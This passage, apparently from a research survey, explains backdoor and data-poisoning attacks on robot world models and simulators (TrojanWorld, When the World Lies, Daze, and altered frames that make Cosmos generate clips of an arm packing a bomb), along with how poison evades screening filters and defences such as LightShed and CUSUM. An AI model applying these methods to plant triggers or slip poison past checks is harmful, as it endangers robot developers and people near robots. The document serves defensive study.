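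The developer trains a new policy inside this model. Its simulated runs pass through states near the anchor, because the attacker built the anchor as a running average of states from clean data. Only the target action avoids the trap in those states, so the policy learns to take that action from clean data alone. The trigger later puts the policy in such a state, and it takes the target action. The backdoor is therefore partly in the encoder and partly in the learned dynamics around the anchor.

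This works only if the developer's new reward predictor gives the trap a low value, which the attacker doesn't control. The attacker places the trap far from ordinary states and relies on that distance to keep the value low.

A planner has no policy that could learn this, so for LeWorldModel the attacker trains through a smooth approximation of the planner's search, which makes the target action the best first move from the anchor. The backdoor still worked when the researchers changed the number of candidate plans and rounds of search. But the attacker has to know whether the developer will plan or train a policy, because each needs a different attack.

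### Results with new controllers

The table gives success rates for the planner and total rewards for the policies. A control counts as "on target" if it is within 0.2 of the attacker's setting.

| Task | Controller | Clean model | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, trigger | Cosine with target | Controls on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | Search | 81% | 78% | 11% | 0.95 | 2 of 2 |
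| TwoRoom | Search | 88% | 87% | 29% | 0.89 | 2 of 2 |
| Push-T | Search | 90% | 82% | 1% | 0.88 | 2 of 2 |
| Cube | Search | 72% | 67% | 25% | 0.69 | 4 of 5 |
| Walker, walking | Policy | 958 | 961 | 42 | 1.00 | 6 of 6 |
| Cheetah, running | Policy | 874 | 861 | 1 | 1.00 | 6 of 6 |
| Quadruped, walking | Policy | 697 | 519 | 209 | 0.95 | 8 of 12 |
| Walker, running | Policy | 491 | 445 | 40 | 0.33 | 4 of 6 |

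In the last row, the attacker had prepared the model for walking, but the developer trained the policy to run. Four joints went to the attacker's settings and two to almost exactly the opposite ones, which accounts for the cosine of about a third. The robot failed just as badly as before, so the attacker could still stop it without knowing its task, but could no longer choose the exact action. Walking and running with the same body are closely related tasks, so this result is only weak evidence of how the trap would work for a very different goal.

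Disrupting an agent was also easier than steering it. When the researchers left out either the trap or the training that holds the target action at the anchor, the walker no longer followed the target, but its reward with the trigger still fell to about 50 or less. The trigger had almost no effect when they left out the part that leads triggered pictures to the anchor.

The researchers attribute the failures to the backdoor because clean models kept most of their performance when shown the same trigger. This holds for most tasks, but on Reacher the trigger cut a clean model's success rate from 81% to 52%, so the red patch itself probably explains a good part of the backdoored model's fall to 11%. The patch doesn't explain the steering, since the clean model's actions weren't particularly similar to the target.

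The quadruped's clean performance fell by a quarter. A developer might notice this drop if the seller had published the original score, but it would be harder to spot in a model with no known baseline. The researchers compared four backdoored DreamerV3 models with seven clean ones on the accuracy of their pictures and predictions. Three of the backdoored models were within the normal range, and one was clearly worse. An attacker can run the same tests before release and discard the models that fail.

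### Access, trigger and effect compared

| | *TrojanWorld* | *When the World Lies* |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker supplies | World model and decision module | World model only |
| Developer adds | Nothing | New policy and reward predictor, or own search |
| Trigger | Sphere in the simulated scene | Mostly changes to the camera picture, such as a red patch |
| After the trigger disappears | Effect persists in agents with memory | Behaviour returns to normal |
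| Lowest clean performance kept | 98.8%, averaged over two tasks | About 75% on one task |

TrojanWorld has the more practical trigger, because the attacker doesn't need access to the camera feed once the robot is in use. In *When the World Lies*, only one of the triggers, a change in the robot's body colour, was part of the simulated scene. The researchers added the others to the finished picture and tested none in the real world. When the trigger was very faint noise, the planner still followed the target on Reacher, but its average success on clean pictures fell to 45% and varied widely between training runs.

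Both studies used DreamerV3, which remembers earlier pictures, but the effect outlasted the trigger only in TrojanWorld. Memory alone therefore doesn't make a backdoor persist. TrojanWorld's attacker trained for persistence with the loss term $\mathcal{L}_c$, which the other attack lacked. In one Reacher test, the planner returned to its original goal as soon as the trigger disappeared and still completed the task every time.

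### Further training by the developer

Developers often fine-tune downloaded world models on clean data. In *When the World Lies*, moderate fine-tuning left the backdoor in place. The walker earned a reward of 952 without the trigger and 17 with it, while with a clean model fine-tuned the same way it earned over 950 in both cases. Much more aggressive fine-tuning closed the gap, with rewards of 648 and 670, but it cut the reward with a clean model to 156. None of the three defences tested against TrojanWorld removed its backdoor while preserving normal performance.

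### Could poisoned data do the same?

Neither study tested an attacker who can only alter data, and parts of both attacks would be hard to reproduce that way. TrojanWorld's training program calculates how the world model must change to shift a frozen policy's action, which no ordinary training loss does. DreamerV3's usual loss also works against the anchor, because it trains the internal state to retain enough detail to redraw the picture, while the attack gives every triggered scene the same state, whatever else is in view.

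The learned dynamics may be easier to corrupt through data. With the ordinary loss, BadDreamer's altered clips were enough to make riders disappear from predictions. But Hu and colleagues' altered records usually did far less damage than installing their false model directly. An attacker with access only to data would probably have less control over the agent than the attackers in these two studies.

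A backdoored model could also produce poisoned data. Liu and colleagues describe a final phase of such attacks in which the robot stores the results of its triggered behaviour as ordinary experience. If a developer later trains on those recordings, the new model learns from actions the attacker chose.

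## Poison passed on through generated robot data

Robot developers have begun to train robots on clips generated by a world model, because real demonstrations usually require a person to steer the robot by remote control (teleoperation) through every new task and setting. *DreamGen* (Jang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes a video generator on a few recordings of a robot, so that it learns how that robot moves. The generator then takes a starting picture and a written instruction and produces a clip of the robot doing the task. The clip contains no motor commands, so another network, the inverse dynamics model, estimates which actions would lead from one frame to the next. The robot's policy trains on the clips and these estimated actions.

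Adding generated clips to 10 to 25 real recordings per task raised a humanoid robot's average success rate from 37% to 46%, and a cheap robot arm's from 21% to 45.5%. The humanoid also learned 14 tasks, such as watering flowers, from generated clips alone. It succeeded at them 43% of the time, compared with 11% for a policy trained only on real recordings of picking up and placing objects. When a robot learns a task only from generated clips, the developer has no real recording of that task to compare them with.

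Poison can also spread through generated data. Liu and colleagues warn that one poisoned generator could produce many bad demonstrations and corrupt policies that weren't trained on the original poison. They base this on attacks such as Nightshade and BadVideo, which corrupted a generator but didn't involve training a robot on its output. The Silent Branding experiments provide some direct evidence for still images, because a second image model picked up a logo from a poisoned model's pictures.

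*Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* shows that an unpoisoned world model can generate poisoned robot data. The attacker sells teleoperated recordings after altering only their video frames. The recorded robot does nothing dangerous, and the stored actions are the ones it performed. When a developer uses an altered frame as the starting point for new data, the world model makes a false prediction, and the policy trains on it. The world model receives the frame only as input and does not train on it. The attacker needs full access to the world model to work out how to alter the frames.

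### Instructions hidden in a picture

One version of the attack targets world models that follow written instructions. Suppose a developer asks for a clip of a robot arm putting a toy train in a gift box, and the starting picture also shows a bomb. The attacker wants the clip to show the arm packing the bomb. He adjusts the picture's colours until the model's denoising steps under the developer's instruction resemble those it would take if the instruction named the bomb.

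The researchers tested this on Cosmos-Predict 2.5, an open world model from NVIDIA, after fine-tuning it on a collection of simulated tasks called LIBERO. They built three scenes with three dangerous objects each:

- a bomb, dynamite or a gun that could go into a gift box
- oil, cardboard or a cereal box that could go on a stove
- a fork, a knife or a grater that could go on a plate bound for the microwave

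For each object and setting, the researchers altered five pictures, generated four clips from each and judged the clips by eye. The table gives the share of clips in which the arm performed the dangerous action, averaged over the three objects in each scene.

| Camera position | Developer's instruction | Gift box | Stove | Microwave | All objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly different from training | Vague | 57% | 35% | 33% | 42% |
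| Slightly different from training | Specific | 43% | 23% | 12% | 26% |
| Same as in training | Vague | 27% | 2% | 17% | 15% |
| Same as in training | Specific | 5% | 0% | 8% | 4% |

With unaltered pictures, the average was about 1%. The attack worked best when the model's inputs were most ambiguous. A seller can add some ambiguity by moving the camera, but the developer writes the instruction. Success also varied greatly between objects, with rates of 100% for the gun and 5% for the oil in the most favourable setting. The stove scenes were probably difficult because the arm in the training data always picked up a skillet or a coffee pot, and the model tended to reproduce those actions.

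The dangerous clips often looked harmless. In nearly all the successful attacks with the grater, the grater turned into something safe, such as a steak, before the arm reached for it. In one clip, the knife became a block of cheese. This apparently happened because the model was generating video to match both the instruction and the altered picture. A real robot that repeated the movement would still pick up the grater.

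Many failed attacks still spoiled the clip because the model invented a different scene or put the requested object straight into the gripper. Training a policy on such clips would probably make it worse at its task, which might be enough for an attacker who only wants to do damage.

The team stopped after generating the clips. They had intended to train a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and written instructions into robot actions, but could not get good enough data. Cosmos's clips sometimes showed impossible grasps or objects appearing from nowhere. The inverse dynamics model was accurate on LIBERO but much less accurate on the new scenes. The experiment therefore did not show whether a robot would learn to put a fork in the microwave this way.

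A few poisoned demonstrations can be enough to corrupt a robot policy trained on them directly. In *!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026), three poisoned episodes reduced a small robot policy's success rate from about 50% to zero whenever the instruction contained a trigger word. The word worked anywhere in the instruction, although it had appeared only at the start during training. This result may not carry over to generated clips, because the inverse dynamics model has to infer the actions from video and could lose the movement the attacker wanted.

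The attack also works only if the developer uses the seller's frames as starting pictures. For its tests on real robots, the DreamGen team took new starting pictures itself, so a seller would have had none to alter. The same altered frames might still do harm if a developer fine-tuned the generator on them, but that would be a different attack, which these experiments didn't test.

### A world that works for only one action

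The other version of the attack targets world models that predict what follows from an action. A developer can train a policy inside such a model by reinforcement learning, or learning through trial, error and reward. Each practice run starts from a recorded frame. The attacker alters some of these frames so that the model predicts normally if the policy takes a target action, but produces a badly degraded future if it does anything else.

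The attacker doesn't change the reward. In the team's tests, the policy earned reward as the predicted state came closer to the goal. After an altered frame, only the target action can still bring the predicted state closer, so the policy learns to take that action whenever it sees the trigger. It learns the task normally from the clean frames. *When the World Lies* similarly penalized every action except one, but its attacker had to train the world model.

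This attack worked from start to finish in one case, a simple navigation task called Single Wall. The researchers trained policies inside DINO-WM with 5% of the starting states altered, repeated the training with five random seeds, and tested the policies in the task's own simulator. When the trigger was present, the policies chose actions close to the target far more often than clean policies did, and in the example shown the agent ran into the bottom right corner. Without the trigger, they did as well as the clean policies. The researchers present the success rates only in a chart.

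The researchers call this the first backdoor planted in a reinforcement-learning policy solely by manipulating a world model. They demonstrated the attack end to end, but on an agent with two controls in a very simple simulated world. They had trouble training policies for the harder Push-T task in DINO-WM at all, so it's unclear how soon developers could use this kind of model to train a useful robot.

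They also tested a larger model, a version of Cosmos that takes actions as input, but they measured only its predictions and didn't train a policy on the videos. They altered frames from DROID, a collection of real robot recordings, and gave them to the model. The closer an action was to the target, the more the resulting video resembled the one generated from the clean frame.

R2-Dreamer was much harder to attack. Even when its input was pure noise, it generated a believable future, though one with no connection to the input. A wrong action therefore led to a different but perfectly usable state, which might be better or worse than the original. To make it worse, the researchers added the model's own estimate of future reward, $\psi$, to the attack:

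$$\min_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}(x', a) + \psi\big(f(e(x'), a)\big) - \psi\big(f(e(x'), a^\dagger)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x'$ is the altered picture, $e$ turns it into a state, and $f$ predicts the next state. The original attack loss $\mathcal{L}$ spoils the prediction for a wrong action $a$. The other two terms make the state after $a$ look less valuable than the state after the target action $a^\dagger$.

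With 25% of the data poisoned, the average error between the policy's action and the target action fell from 0.49 to 0.08 on the Cartpole task and from 1.41 to 0.51 on Reacher. The policy performed no worse without the trigger. But few attackers could supply a quarter of the data, and on Reacher the policy's actions were still far from the target.

### More bad clips, but not a larger share

If a developer generates many clips from each recording, an attacker gets many bad examples from one altered frame. Suppose 10 of 1,000 recordings are altered and the developer generates 100 clips from each. At the 42% success rate in the table, the altered recordings would produce about 420 dangerous clips. These would make up only 0.42% of the 100,000 clips, because the developer also generates 100 clips from each clean recording.

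Whether this helps the attacker depends on which affects a robot policy more, the number of bad examples or their share of the training data. The number mattered more in Souly and colleagues' experiments with rare triggers in language models, but no experiment described here shows which matters more for robots. A poisoned generator could do more harm than a few altered frames, since it might also corrupt the clips it generates from clean recordings.

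### Simulators that punish disobedience

Conventional simulators can pass on poison too. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) showed how someone who distributes a simulator could plant a backdoor in policies trained with it. Many simulators only receive actions and return the next state, while the code of the developer training the policy calculates the reward. Earlier backdoor attacks on reinforcement learning had to read or change rewards, but the paper's attack, Daze, does neither.

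It relies on the fact that random actions are a bad strategy in almost every task. The simulator occasionally adds the trigger to what the agent sees. If the agent responds with the target action, training continues as though nothing had happened. Otherwise, the simulator ignores the agent's choices for a while and carries out random actions instead. The number of random steps grows with the largest gap between any control $a_j$ and its target $a_j^\dagger$:

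$$n = \Big\lceil k\,\max_j \big|a_j - a_j^\dagger\big| \Big\rceil$$

The constant $k$ sets how severe the punishment is. Random moves usually lead to a low reward, so the developer's own reward function trains the agent to obey the trigger. An agent that always obeys avoids the random moves, so the best policy in the tampered simulator is also the best policy in an untampered one when the trigger is absent. Rathbun and colleagues prove this, assuming that acting at random is never optimal.

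The table gives their results in simulation. Intersection and Waiter are tasks they later tried on real robots.

| Task | Steps with trigger | Steps with random actions | Attack success | Reward without trigger, clean training | Reward without trigger, poisoned training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 1% | 2.0% | 92.4% | 1,736 | 1,628 |
| Hopper | 1% | 0.3% | 94.1% | 2,085 | 2,322 |
| Reacher | 1% | 0.19% | 98.5% | −5.4 | −5.1 |
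| Intersection | 1% | 2.3% | 92.3% | 238 | 227 |
| Waiter | 1% | 1.7% | 93.2% | 441 | 393 |
| Four Atari games | 0.3% | 0.12–0.23% | 97.6–99.9% | – | – |

Clean performance mostly changed little, though the Waiter policy lost 11% of its reward. The severity of the punishment mattered much more than the amount of poison. On Hopper, with the trigger in 1% of steps, the attack's success rate rose from 40% with the mildest punishment to 96% with the harshest. At the severity used in the main tests, it stayed between 86% and 94% as the trigger rate varied from 0.25% to 2%.

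The policies also misbehaved on physical robots. Rathbun and colleagues believe this is a first for backdoors in reinforcement learning. The trigger was a plus-shaped piece of foam hanging from the ceiling. When it was in view, a small wheeled robot drove into another robot at a crossing instead of waiting. A larger robot carrying a ball on a plate turned sharply, hit a wall and dropped the ball. The evidence is videos and recorded speeds from individual runs, which show that the backdoor can work on real hardware but not how often it does.

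A developer who watches the training may not notice anything odd. Developers often add random disturbances to a simulator so that the policy can cope with faulty sensors and imprecise motors. Daze's random actions and altered views could pass for such disturbances, especially when thousands of simulations run at once. As an immediate precaution, Rathbun and colleagues recommend open-source or in-house simulators, whose code people can check. This helps little with a world model, because its learned dynamics are spread across millions or billions of parameters that nobody can read like code.

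### What inspection can find

Watching the source recordings won't reveal what the altered frames do to a world model, because the robot behaves safely and its recorded actions match its movements. A careful buyer might notice the altered colours, since the researchers allowed fairly large changes, but they expect later attacks to need smaller ones. A single altered frame might also look different from its neighbours, unless the attacker altered the whole recording. The researchers didn't test either way of detecting the attack.

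The buyer has to run the world model on a frame to see its effect, and one safe clip is weak evidence that the frame is harmless. If an altered frame leads to a dangerous clip 15% of the time, and the clips are independent, five clips will all be safe 44% of the time. The result may also change with the instruction, so a test with a specific instruction could miss an attack that works with a vague one.

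Automatic checks did poorly. The team showed Qwen3-VL, a model that describes pictures and video, ten clips of the arm picking up each of the nine dangerous objects. The model labelled only two-thirds of the clips correctly, and one in ten of those with the fork. The test included no safe clips, so even the perfect scores for oil and cardboard don't show that the model could tell safe clips from dangerous ones. The safety filter supplied with Cosmos detected none of the altered pictures and also accepted a direct instruction to pick up a handgun.

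A person could also miss the danger if the grater has already turned into a steak. They can spot the substitution only by comparing the clip with its starting picture, so the developer needs to know which picture the clip started from.

### Records for generated clips

Liu and colleagues recommend keeping records of where both real recordings and generated rollouts come from. Hu and colleagues call for more work on tracking the origin of training data. Labeling a generated clip with only the name of the company that sold the source recording would be misleading, because no robot performed the movement in the clip. A useful record would probably identify the source recording and starting frame, the instruction or actions, the exact version of the world model, the random seed and the model that estimated the actions.

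With such a record, a developer who found one dangerous clip could trace it to its starting frame and check every other clip made from that frame. If several dangerous clips came from unrelated recordings but the same world model, the model would be the more likely source. The seed and model version would also let the developer regenerate the clip and see whether a clean copy of the starting frame gave a different result. These benefits are inferred from how the attacks work, since none of the studies tested whether better records would have limited the damage.

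Liu and colleagues found no standard test for contamination through generated data. They recommend checking whether generated clips obey physical laws and safety rules, not just how good they look. They also want developers to keep simulated rollouts, human corrections and logs from real robots separate until someone has validated them.

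## Screening data before training

A developer who removes poisoned samples before training doesn't have to repair the model afterwards. Most training data already passes through several filters, but developers designed those filters to improve quality, not to stop attackers.

### What a video pipeline removes

Raw web video contains scene changes, still pictures, blurred footage and many duplicates. Developers usually start by cutting each recording wherever the picture changes abruptly, so that every clip shows one continuous shot. They then score the clips for visual quality, discard those with too little movement and remove near-duplicates. A captioning model describes the remaining clips, as was done for the Panda-70M dataset.

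Recaptioning the training data probably removes the most poison, because it replaces false captions and nonsense trigger words. It doesn't help if the poison is in the footage or the trigger is an ordinary phrase such as "camera pans slowly".

The program that cuts recordings into shots detects changes across most of the picture. It would therefore miss the rider who vanishes from BadDreamer's clips, because the road around him stays the same. It would also miss the changes in BadVideo's billboards and moods, because they are gradual.

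A motion filter might catch a clip that freezes, as BadAction's do, but it could also keep such a clip because the first part moves normally. Comparing the recorded camera moves with the movement in the picture would be a better test, since BadAction's records show a moving camera while the picture stands still. (BadAction's own attacker trains the model himself, so no filter would stop him. The check would matter if someone tried the same trick through data alone.)

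Removing duplicates limits an attacker who posts one effective poisoned clip many times. But if the attacker made that clip by editing an existing one, the two are near-duplicates, and a program that keeps whichever copy it finds first could discard the clean original.

These are predictions based on how the filters work. In the BadVideo and BadDreamer experiments, the poisoned clips went straight into the fine-tuning set, so the results don't show how many would have passed a screening pipeline like this. There is more evidence for still images.

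### Nightshade against five filters

Shan and colleagues tested five methods for finding or neutralizing Nightshade's pictures, which look normal to people but which the generator's encoder represents as something else. They assumed that the developer has both the poisoning technique and the model the attacker used to prepare the poison. They made 300 poisoned samples for each concept. The table gives the results for four of the five methods.

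| Method | Poisoned samples caught | Clean samples flagged | Drop in attack success after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| High training loss | 47% | 10% | Under 5% |
| Image-text alignment, mislabelled pictures | 89% | 10% | – |
| Image-text alignment, Nightshade pictures | 47% | 10% | Under 4% |
| New captions for every picture | – | – | Under 6% |
| Unusual gradients | Under 32% | 10% | – |

To filter by training loss, the developer runs a clean, already trained model on each sample and discards those with the highest loss. Poisoned samples tend to have a high loss because they contradict what the model has learned, but so do many ordinary web pictures. The filter missed 159 of the 300 poisoned samples, and about 100 are enough for the attack.

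An alignment filter scores how well each caption fits its picture. It caught most of the mislabelled pictures, but fewer than half of Nightshade's. Shan and colleagues think this is because a generator's encoder needs fine detail to redraw a picture, whereas an alignment model needs only enough detail to match the picture with a text. Alterations that change the encoder's output may therefore hardly affect the alignment model's score. They suggest that a developer could train an alignment model that responds to the same details as the generator, but they did not try it.

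Replacing the captions failed for a similar reason. The researchers used the captioning model BLIP to recaption every picture in the dataset. When the poison targeted "dog", BLIP would often still write "dog" or a related word, so the generator received the altered picture with the caption the attacker wanted. Automatic captioning is therefore a poor defence against Nightshade, although it works well against mislabelled pictures. BLIP is an old model, and a newer one might respond differently to the alterations.

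The gradient test measures how training on each sample would change the model. A program learns the usual range of these changes and flags samples outside it. With 1% of the dataset poisoned, the test caught less than a third of the poison. Nightshade's strength comes from many samples that all push the model in the same direction, and a test that examines samples one at a time can't detect that pattern. Searching for groups of samples with unusually similar gradients might work better, although a large batch of ordinary product photographs could also form such a group.

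### Counting words

In the fifth method, the developer counts how often each concept appears in the captions and looks for sudden increases. To do this, the developer needs to know the normal frequency, which changes with the news, fashions and the countries the data comes from.

Poisoning is hard to detect from a rise in a concept's frequency, because frequencies vary widely even between random samples of the same dataset. Shan and colleagues drew two samples of 500,000 pictures from LAION-5B and repeated this ten times. On average, more than 19% of concepts differed in frequency by over 30% between the two samples. Adding 300 poisoned pictures raised the frequency by less than 30% for more than 91% of the concepts they attacked. A developer who set the detection threshold low enough to catch those attacks would have to investigate more than 19% of all concepts.

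The result depends on how common the attacked concepts are. Adding 300 pictures increases a concept's total by less than 30% only if it already had more than 1,000. In a set of a million pictures, 1,000 is 0.1%, roughly the frequency of "dog" in LAION-Aesthetic. Most concepts in that collection are rarer, with fewer than 400 pictures per million, so 300 more would be an increase of over 75%.

The increase would be much easier to see in a small update. Among 100,000 new pictures, about 100 would normally have captions that mention dogs, and the attack would raise this to 400. Random sampling almost never causes a jump of that size, though a popular film about dogs might. Counting words therefore looks more useful for updates than it did in the test. The developer can use the counts to find which concept to examine, but someone still has to work out which of the 400 pictures are poisoned.

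### Most flagged pictures are clean

Shan and colleagues also report precision, the share of flagged samples that really are poisoned. It was 73% for the loss filter and 63% for the alignment filter on Nightshade's pictures. These figures make the filters sound more useful than they would be in practice, because precision depends on how much poison the dataset contains. If a share $q$ of the data is poisoned, and the filter catches a share $r$ of the poison and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the clean samples, then

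$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,q}{r\,q + f\,(1-q)}$$

Based on the published numbers, about 37% of the samples in the loss test and about 27% in the alignment test must have been poisoned. Few attackers could supply that large a share of a web dataset.

Suppose instead that an update of 100,000 pictures contains 300 poisoned ones. A filter that catches 47% of the poisoned pictures finds 141. At a false positive rate of 10%, it also flags 9,970 of the 99,700 clean pictures. Only 141 of the 10,111 flagged pictures, or 1.4%, are poisoned. A person checking them would look at about 72 pictures for each poisoned one, and might not recognise it because Nightshade's pictures look normal.

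If the developer deleted everything the filter flags, they would lose a tenth of the clean data and still have 159 poisoned pictures. Shan and colleagues add that the clean pictures lost are often the unusual ones, which help a generator with rare subjects.

The same filter would be more useful on a heavily poisoned fine-tuning set. BadDreamer's highest poisoning rate was 5%. At that rate, if a filter with the same error rates existed for driving clips, about 20% of the windows it flagged would be poisoned.

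Grouping the results by concept would also help. Suppose the 300 poisoned pictures target a concept with only 40 clean pictures in the update. The filter would flag about 141 of the poisoned pictures and four of the clean ones, or 43% of the pictures captioned with that concept, compared with 10% in the rest of the dataset. So a filter too weak to identify individual poisoned pictures might still show which concept is under attack. But some concepts have high false positive rates without any poison, for instance because captions containing abstract words such as "freedom" often fit their pictures badly.

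### A detector for one known attack

A detector can do far better if its makers have examples of the attack. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) used artists' publicly available protection tools to get such examples for *LightShed*. Anyone can run Nightshade on clean pictures to make as many poisoned ones as they need. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) describes LightShed's method as supervised learning from pairs of clean and protected pictures.

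LightShed uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds something from the compressed version. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains how it works. The first half of the network learns to suppress the subject of the picture, and the second half learns to rebuild only the alteration, $\hat{\delta}$. The program then measures how varied this rebuilt alteration is, using the Shannon entropy

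$$H(\hat{\delta}) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of the map that has value $k$. A blank map has an entropy of zero, and a detailed pattern has a higher one. If the entropy exceeds a threshold, LightShed flags the picture as poisoned and subtracts the alteration:

$$x_{\text{clean}} = x - \hat{\delta}$$

LightShed works because protection tools leave alterations that are more regular than the pictures underneath, so a network can learn to separate the two. It could still reconstruct the alterations when a picture had been protected with several tools or moderately processed afterwards. A single trained model also recognised alterations from several different tools.

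In Foerster and colleagues' tests, LightShed caught 99.98% of the pictures poisoned with Nightshade and wrongly flagged no clean ones. The test must have included at least about 4,000 poisoned pictures, since a single miss among fewer would have produced a lower catch rate. If there were also 4,000 clean pictures, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as 0.075%, at the 95% confidence level.

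Even that rate would be good enough for most purposes. In the update of 100,000 pictures, screening would flag nearly all of the 300 poisoned pictures and about 75 clean ones, so at least four in five flagged pictures would be poisoned. A developer could delete everything flagged and lose very little clean data.

These results apply only to attacks that LightShed has learned. According to the University of Cambridge, LightShed looks for known poisoning techniques, which it learns from publicly available examples. If an attacker writes a new program and keeps it private, a detector has no examples to learn from. The makers of protection tools can also change how their tools alter pictures. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations* cites LightShed's success as a reason to explore less regular alterations that vary across the picture and adapt to its level of detail. A developer would have to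 retrain the detector after each such change, and pictures scraped in the meantime could go undetected.

When Shan and colleagues introduced Nightshade, they argued that even a good detector would give artists what they wanted from an opt-out request, as long as the company left the poisoned pictures it found out of training. They also pointed out that any detector has to work on millions or billions of pictures. The first argument holds for a filter that discards pictures but not for LightShed, which returns a picture that the company can train on. LightShed's developers share their code only for research and only by email request, according to the project page, but a company with its own engineers could build something similar.

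Cleaning may not require a detector. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models* describes removing protection from a picture by having an ordinary image-to-image model redraw it, without any examples of the protection. On Van Gogh paintings protected by Mist, another tool against style copying, this method did better than one that used clean reference pictures. This result doesn't show that redrawing would also remove Nightshade's alterations. A developer who didn't know which pictures were poisoned would have to redraw the whole collection, which would take a lot of computation and alter the clean pictures too.

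### When a recorded state doesn't fit the prediction

World models come with a natural way of checking their training data. If a developer already has a good model, it can predict what should have followed each recorded state and action. The residual is the distance between that prediction and the next state in the record:

$$x_t = \big\| s_{t+1} - P_{\text{ref}}(s_t, a_t) \big\|_2$$

Here $P_{\text{ref}}$ is the trusted reference model. A large residual means either that someone has altered the record or that the reference model is wrong about that situation. The second is common because developers fine-tune a model on situations it predicts poorly. For example, a robot walking on ice for the first time will produce large residuals, and a strict filter would delete the records the robot most needs to learn from.

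The residual test catches careless attacks. On the pushing task, an attack that moved each recorded state towards a less valuable one raised the average residual, measured relative to the size of the prediction, from 0.080 to 0.098. SWAAP, which penalizes conspicuous changes, raised it only to 0.081, according to Hu and colleagues.

Even copying the false model's predictions into the selected records didn't raise the average on the walking humanoid. It was 0.087, compared with 0.090 for clean data. A false record can therefore fit the reference model as well as a true one does.

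These averages partly hide the attacker's changes, because 90% of the records in the main tests were clean. On the running cheetah, the average residual rose from 0.028 to 0.034. If the poisoned tenth of the records caused all of that rise, their residuals increased by about 0.06, to roughly three times the normal level. On soccer, the same calculation gives about twice the normal level. Testing records individually might have caught some of the poisoned ones, depending on how widely clean residuals vary. On other tasks, such as twirling a pen, the average did not change.

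The attacker is more constrained when the records form a sequence, because each state appears in two neighbouring records and he has to change both copies to avoid a contradiction. When Hu and colleagues did this on the walking humanoid, the average residual was 0.102 with only 5% of the records altered, compared with 0.090 in the main test, where 10% were altered. Checking both the residuals and the agreement between neighbouring records would therefore make the attack harder, even if neither check is reliable alone.

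### Adding up small deviations

Each altered record may look normal when the deviations are small, so Hu and colleagues also tried a CUSUM test, short for cumulative sum. It keeps a running total of how far the residuals exceed their usual level:

$$S_t = \max\big(0,\ S_{t-1} + x_t - m - \kappa\big)$$

The usual level $m$ is the median residual in clean data, and $\kappa$ is an allowance for normal variation. Suppose $m$ is 0.33 and $\kappa$ is 0.02. A single residual of 0.45 adds 0.10 to the total, which shrinks again as normal records follow. Ten consecutive residuals of 0.37 add 0.20. The test therefore responds more strongly to a long run of small deviations than to a single larger one.

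The researchers used 50,000 clean transitions to set the usual level and chose an alarm threshold that should flag 5% of clean recordings. They scored each recording by the highest total it reached. In the table, $\alpha$ is the weight of SWAAP's penalty, so a higher value means a more cautious attack. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a random poisoned recording scores higher than a random clean one, and an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

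| Task | $\alpha$ | AUC | Poisoned recordings flagged | Clean recordings flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, walking | 0.1 | 0.665 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Humanoid, walking | 0.5 | 0.530 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Humanoid, walking | 0.9 | 0.520 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Humanoid, walking | 0.99 | 0.520 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Arm, pushing | 0.1 | 0.864 | 20 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Arm, pushing | 0.5 | 0.550 | 4 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
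| Arm, pushing | 0.9 | 0.509 | 4 of 50 | 3 of 50 |

On the pushing task, the test clearly detects the reckless version of the attack. At the settings Hu and colleagues used in their main experiments, it does no better than chance on either task. The humanoid task has only ten recordings of each kind, which is too few to say much about smaller differences, and an AUC of 0.665 could easily be luck.

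A CUSUM test may also be a poor match for this attack. It works best on an unbroken run of deviations, but SWAAP poisons whichever records suit the attack, up to a tenth of all records. If these are scattered, the clean records between them bring the test's running sum back down. Hu and colleagues say their results don't rule out stronger detectors.

A developer could also improve the chance of detecting altered records by using a second reference model that the attacker hasn't seen. SWAAP's penalty copies the errors of the original model, which the attacker knows exactly, and the defender in these tests used that same model as a reference. A separately trained model would make different errors, so the altered records might stand out more. The experiments didn't include this, and it might not help if both models had trained on similar data and made similar errors.

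Plotting the data didn't expose the attack either. When Hu and colleagues plotted the humanoid's 512-number internal codes along the two directions with the most variation, the altered states largely overlapped with the clean ones. The team treats this only as a rough check, since the two groups could still differ in the other directions.

### Would a tracker notice the vanishing rider?

An automatic check for object permanence could look for the vanishing riders in BadDreamer's clips. It would track people and vehicles from frame to frame and flag any that disappeared without leaving the picture or passing behind something.

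Such a check would probably flag many of the poisoned clips that Shuai and colleagues built. They made the rider's size and position change as they would if he were approaching, so a tracker should be able to follow him easily until he vanishes. Their experiments don't test this.

False alarms would be the main problem with a check for people who disappear between frames. In real traffic, cyclists turn into side streets, vans hide pedestrians, and detection software loses small or dark figures for a few frames. At two frames a second, a close oncoming cyclist could also pass the car between frames and correctly be missing from the next one. The check would need to estimate where each person should be, not just whether they are still visible.

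Screening clips by their training loss under a clean world model might be less effective than tracking objects. A clip in which the rider disappears would have a high loss if the model gave his disappearance a very low probability. But Shuai and colleagues' clean model lost the rider in nearly a fifth of their main tests, so the clip's loss may not be high enough to stand out from that of other difficult clips.

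The edits may also leave traces. Shuai and colleagues inserted the rider partly by hand and partly with prompt-based image editing. Software that looks for edited pictures might find differences in noise or compression around him, though better editing tools would leave fewer.

A more careful attacker could avoid both kinds of check by making the false future physically possible. For instance, the clips could always show the rider turning off the road just before reaching the car. Each clip would look plausible, and only the pattern across many clips would be wrong.

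### File hashes and signatures

BadDreamer's poisoned frames would be easy to find by comparing hashes. Its clips come from nuScenes, a public dataset, so anyone with a trusted copy could check each frame's cryptographic hash against the original's. The hashes of edited frames wouldn't match, however natural the rider looked.

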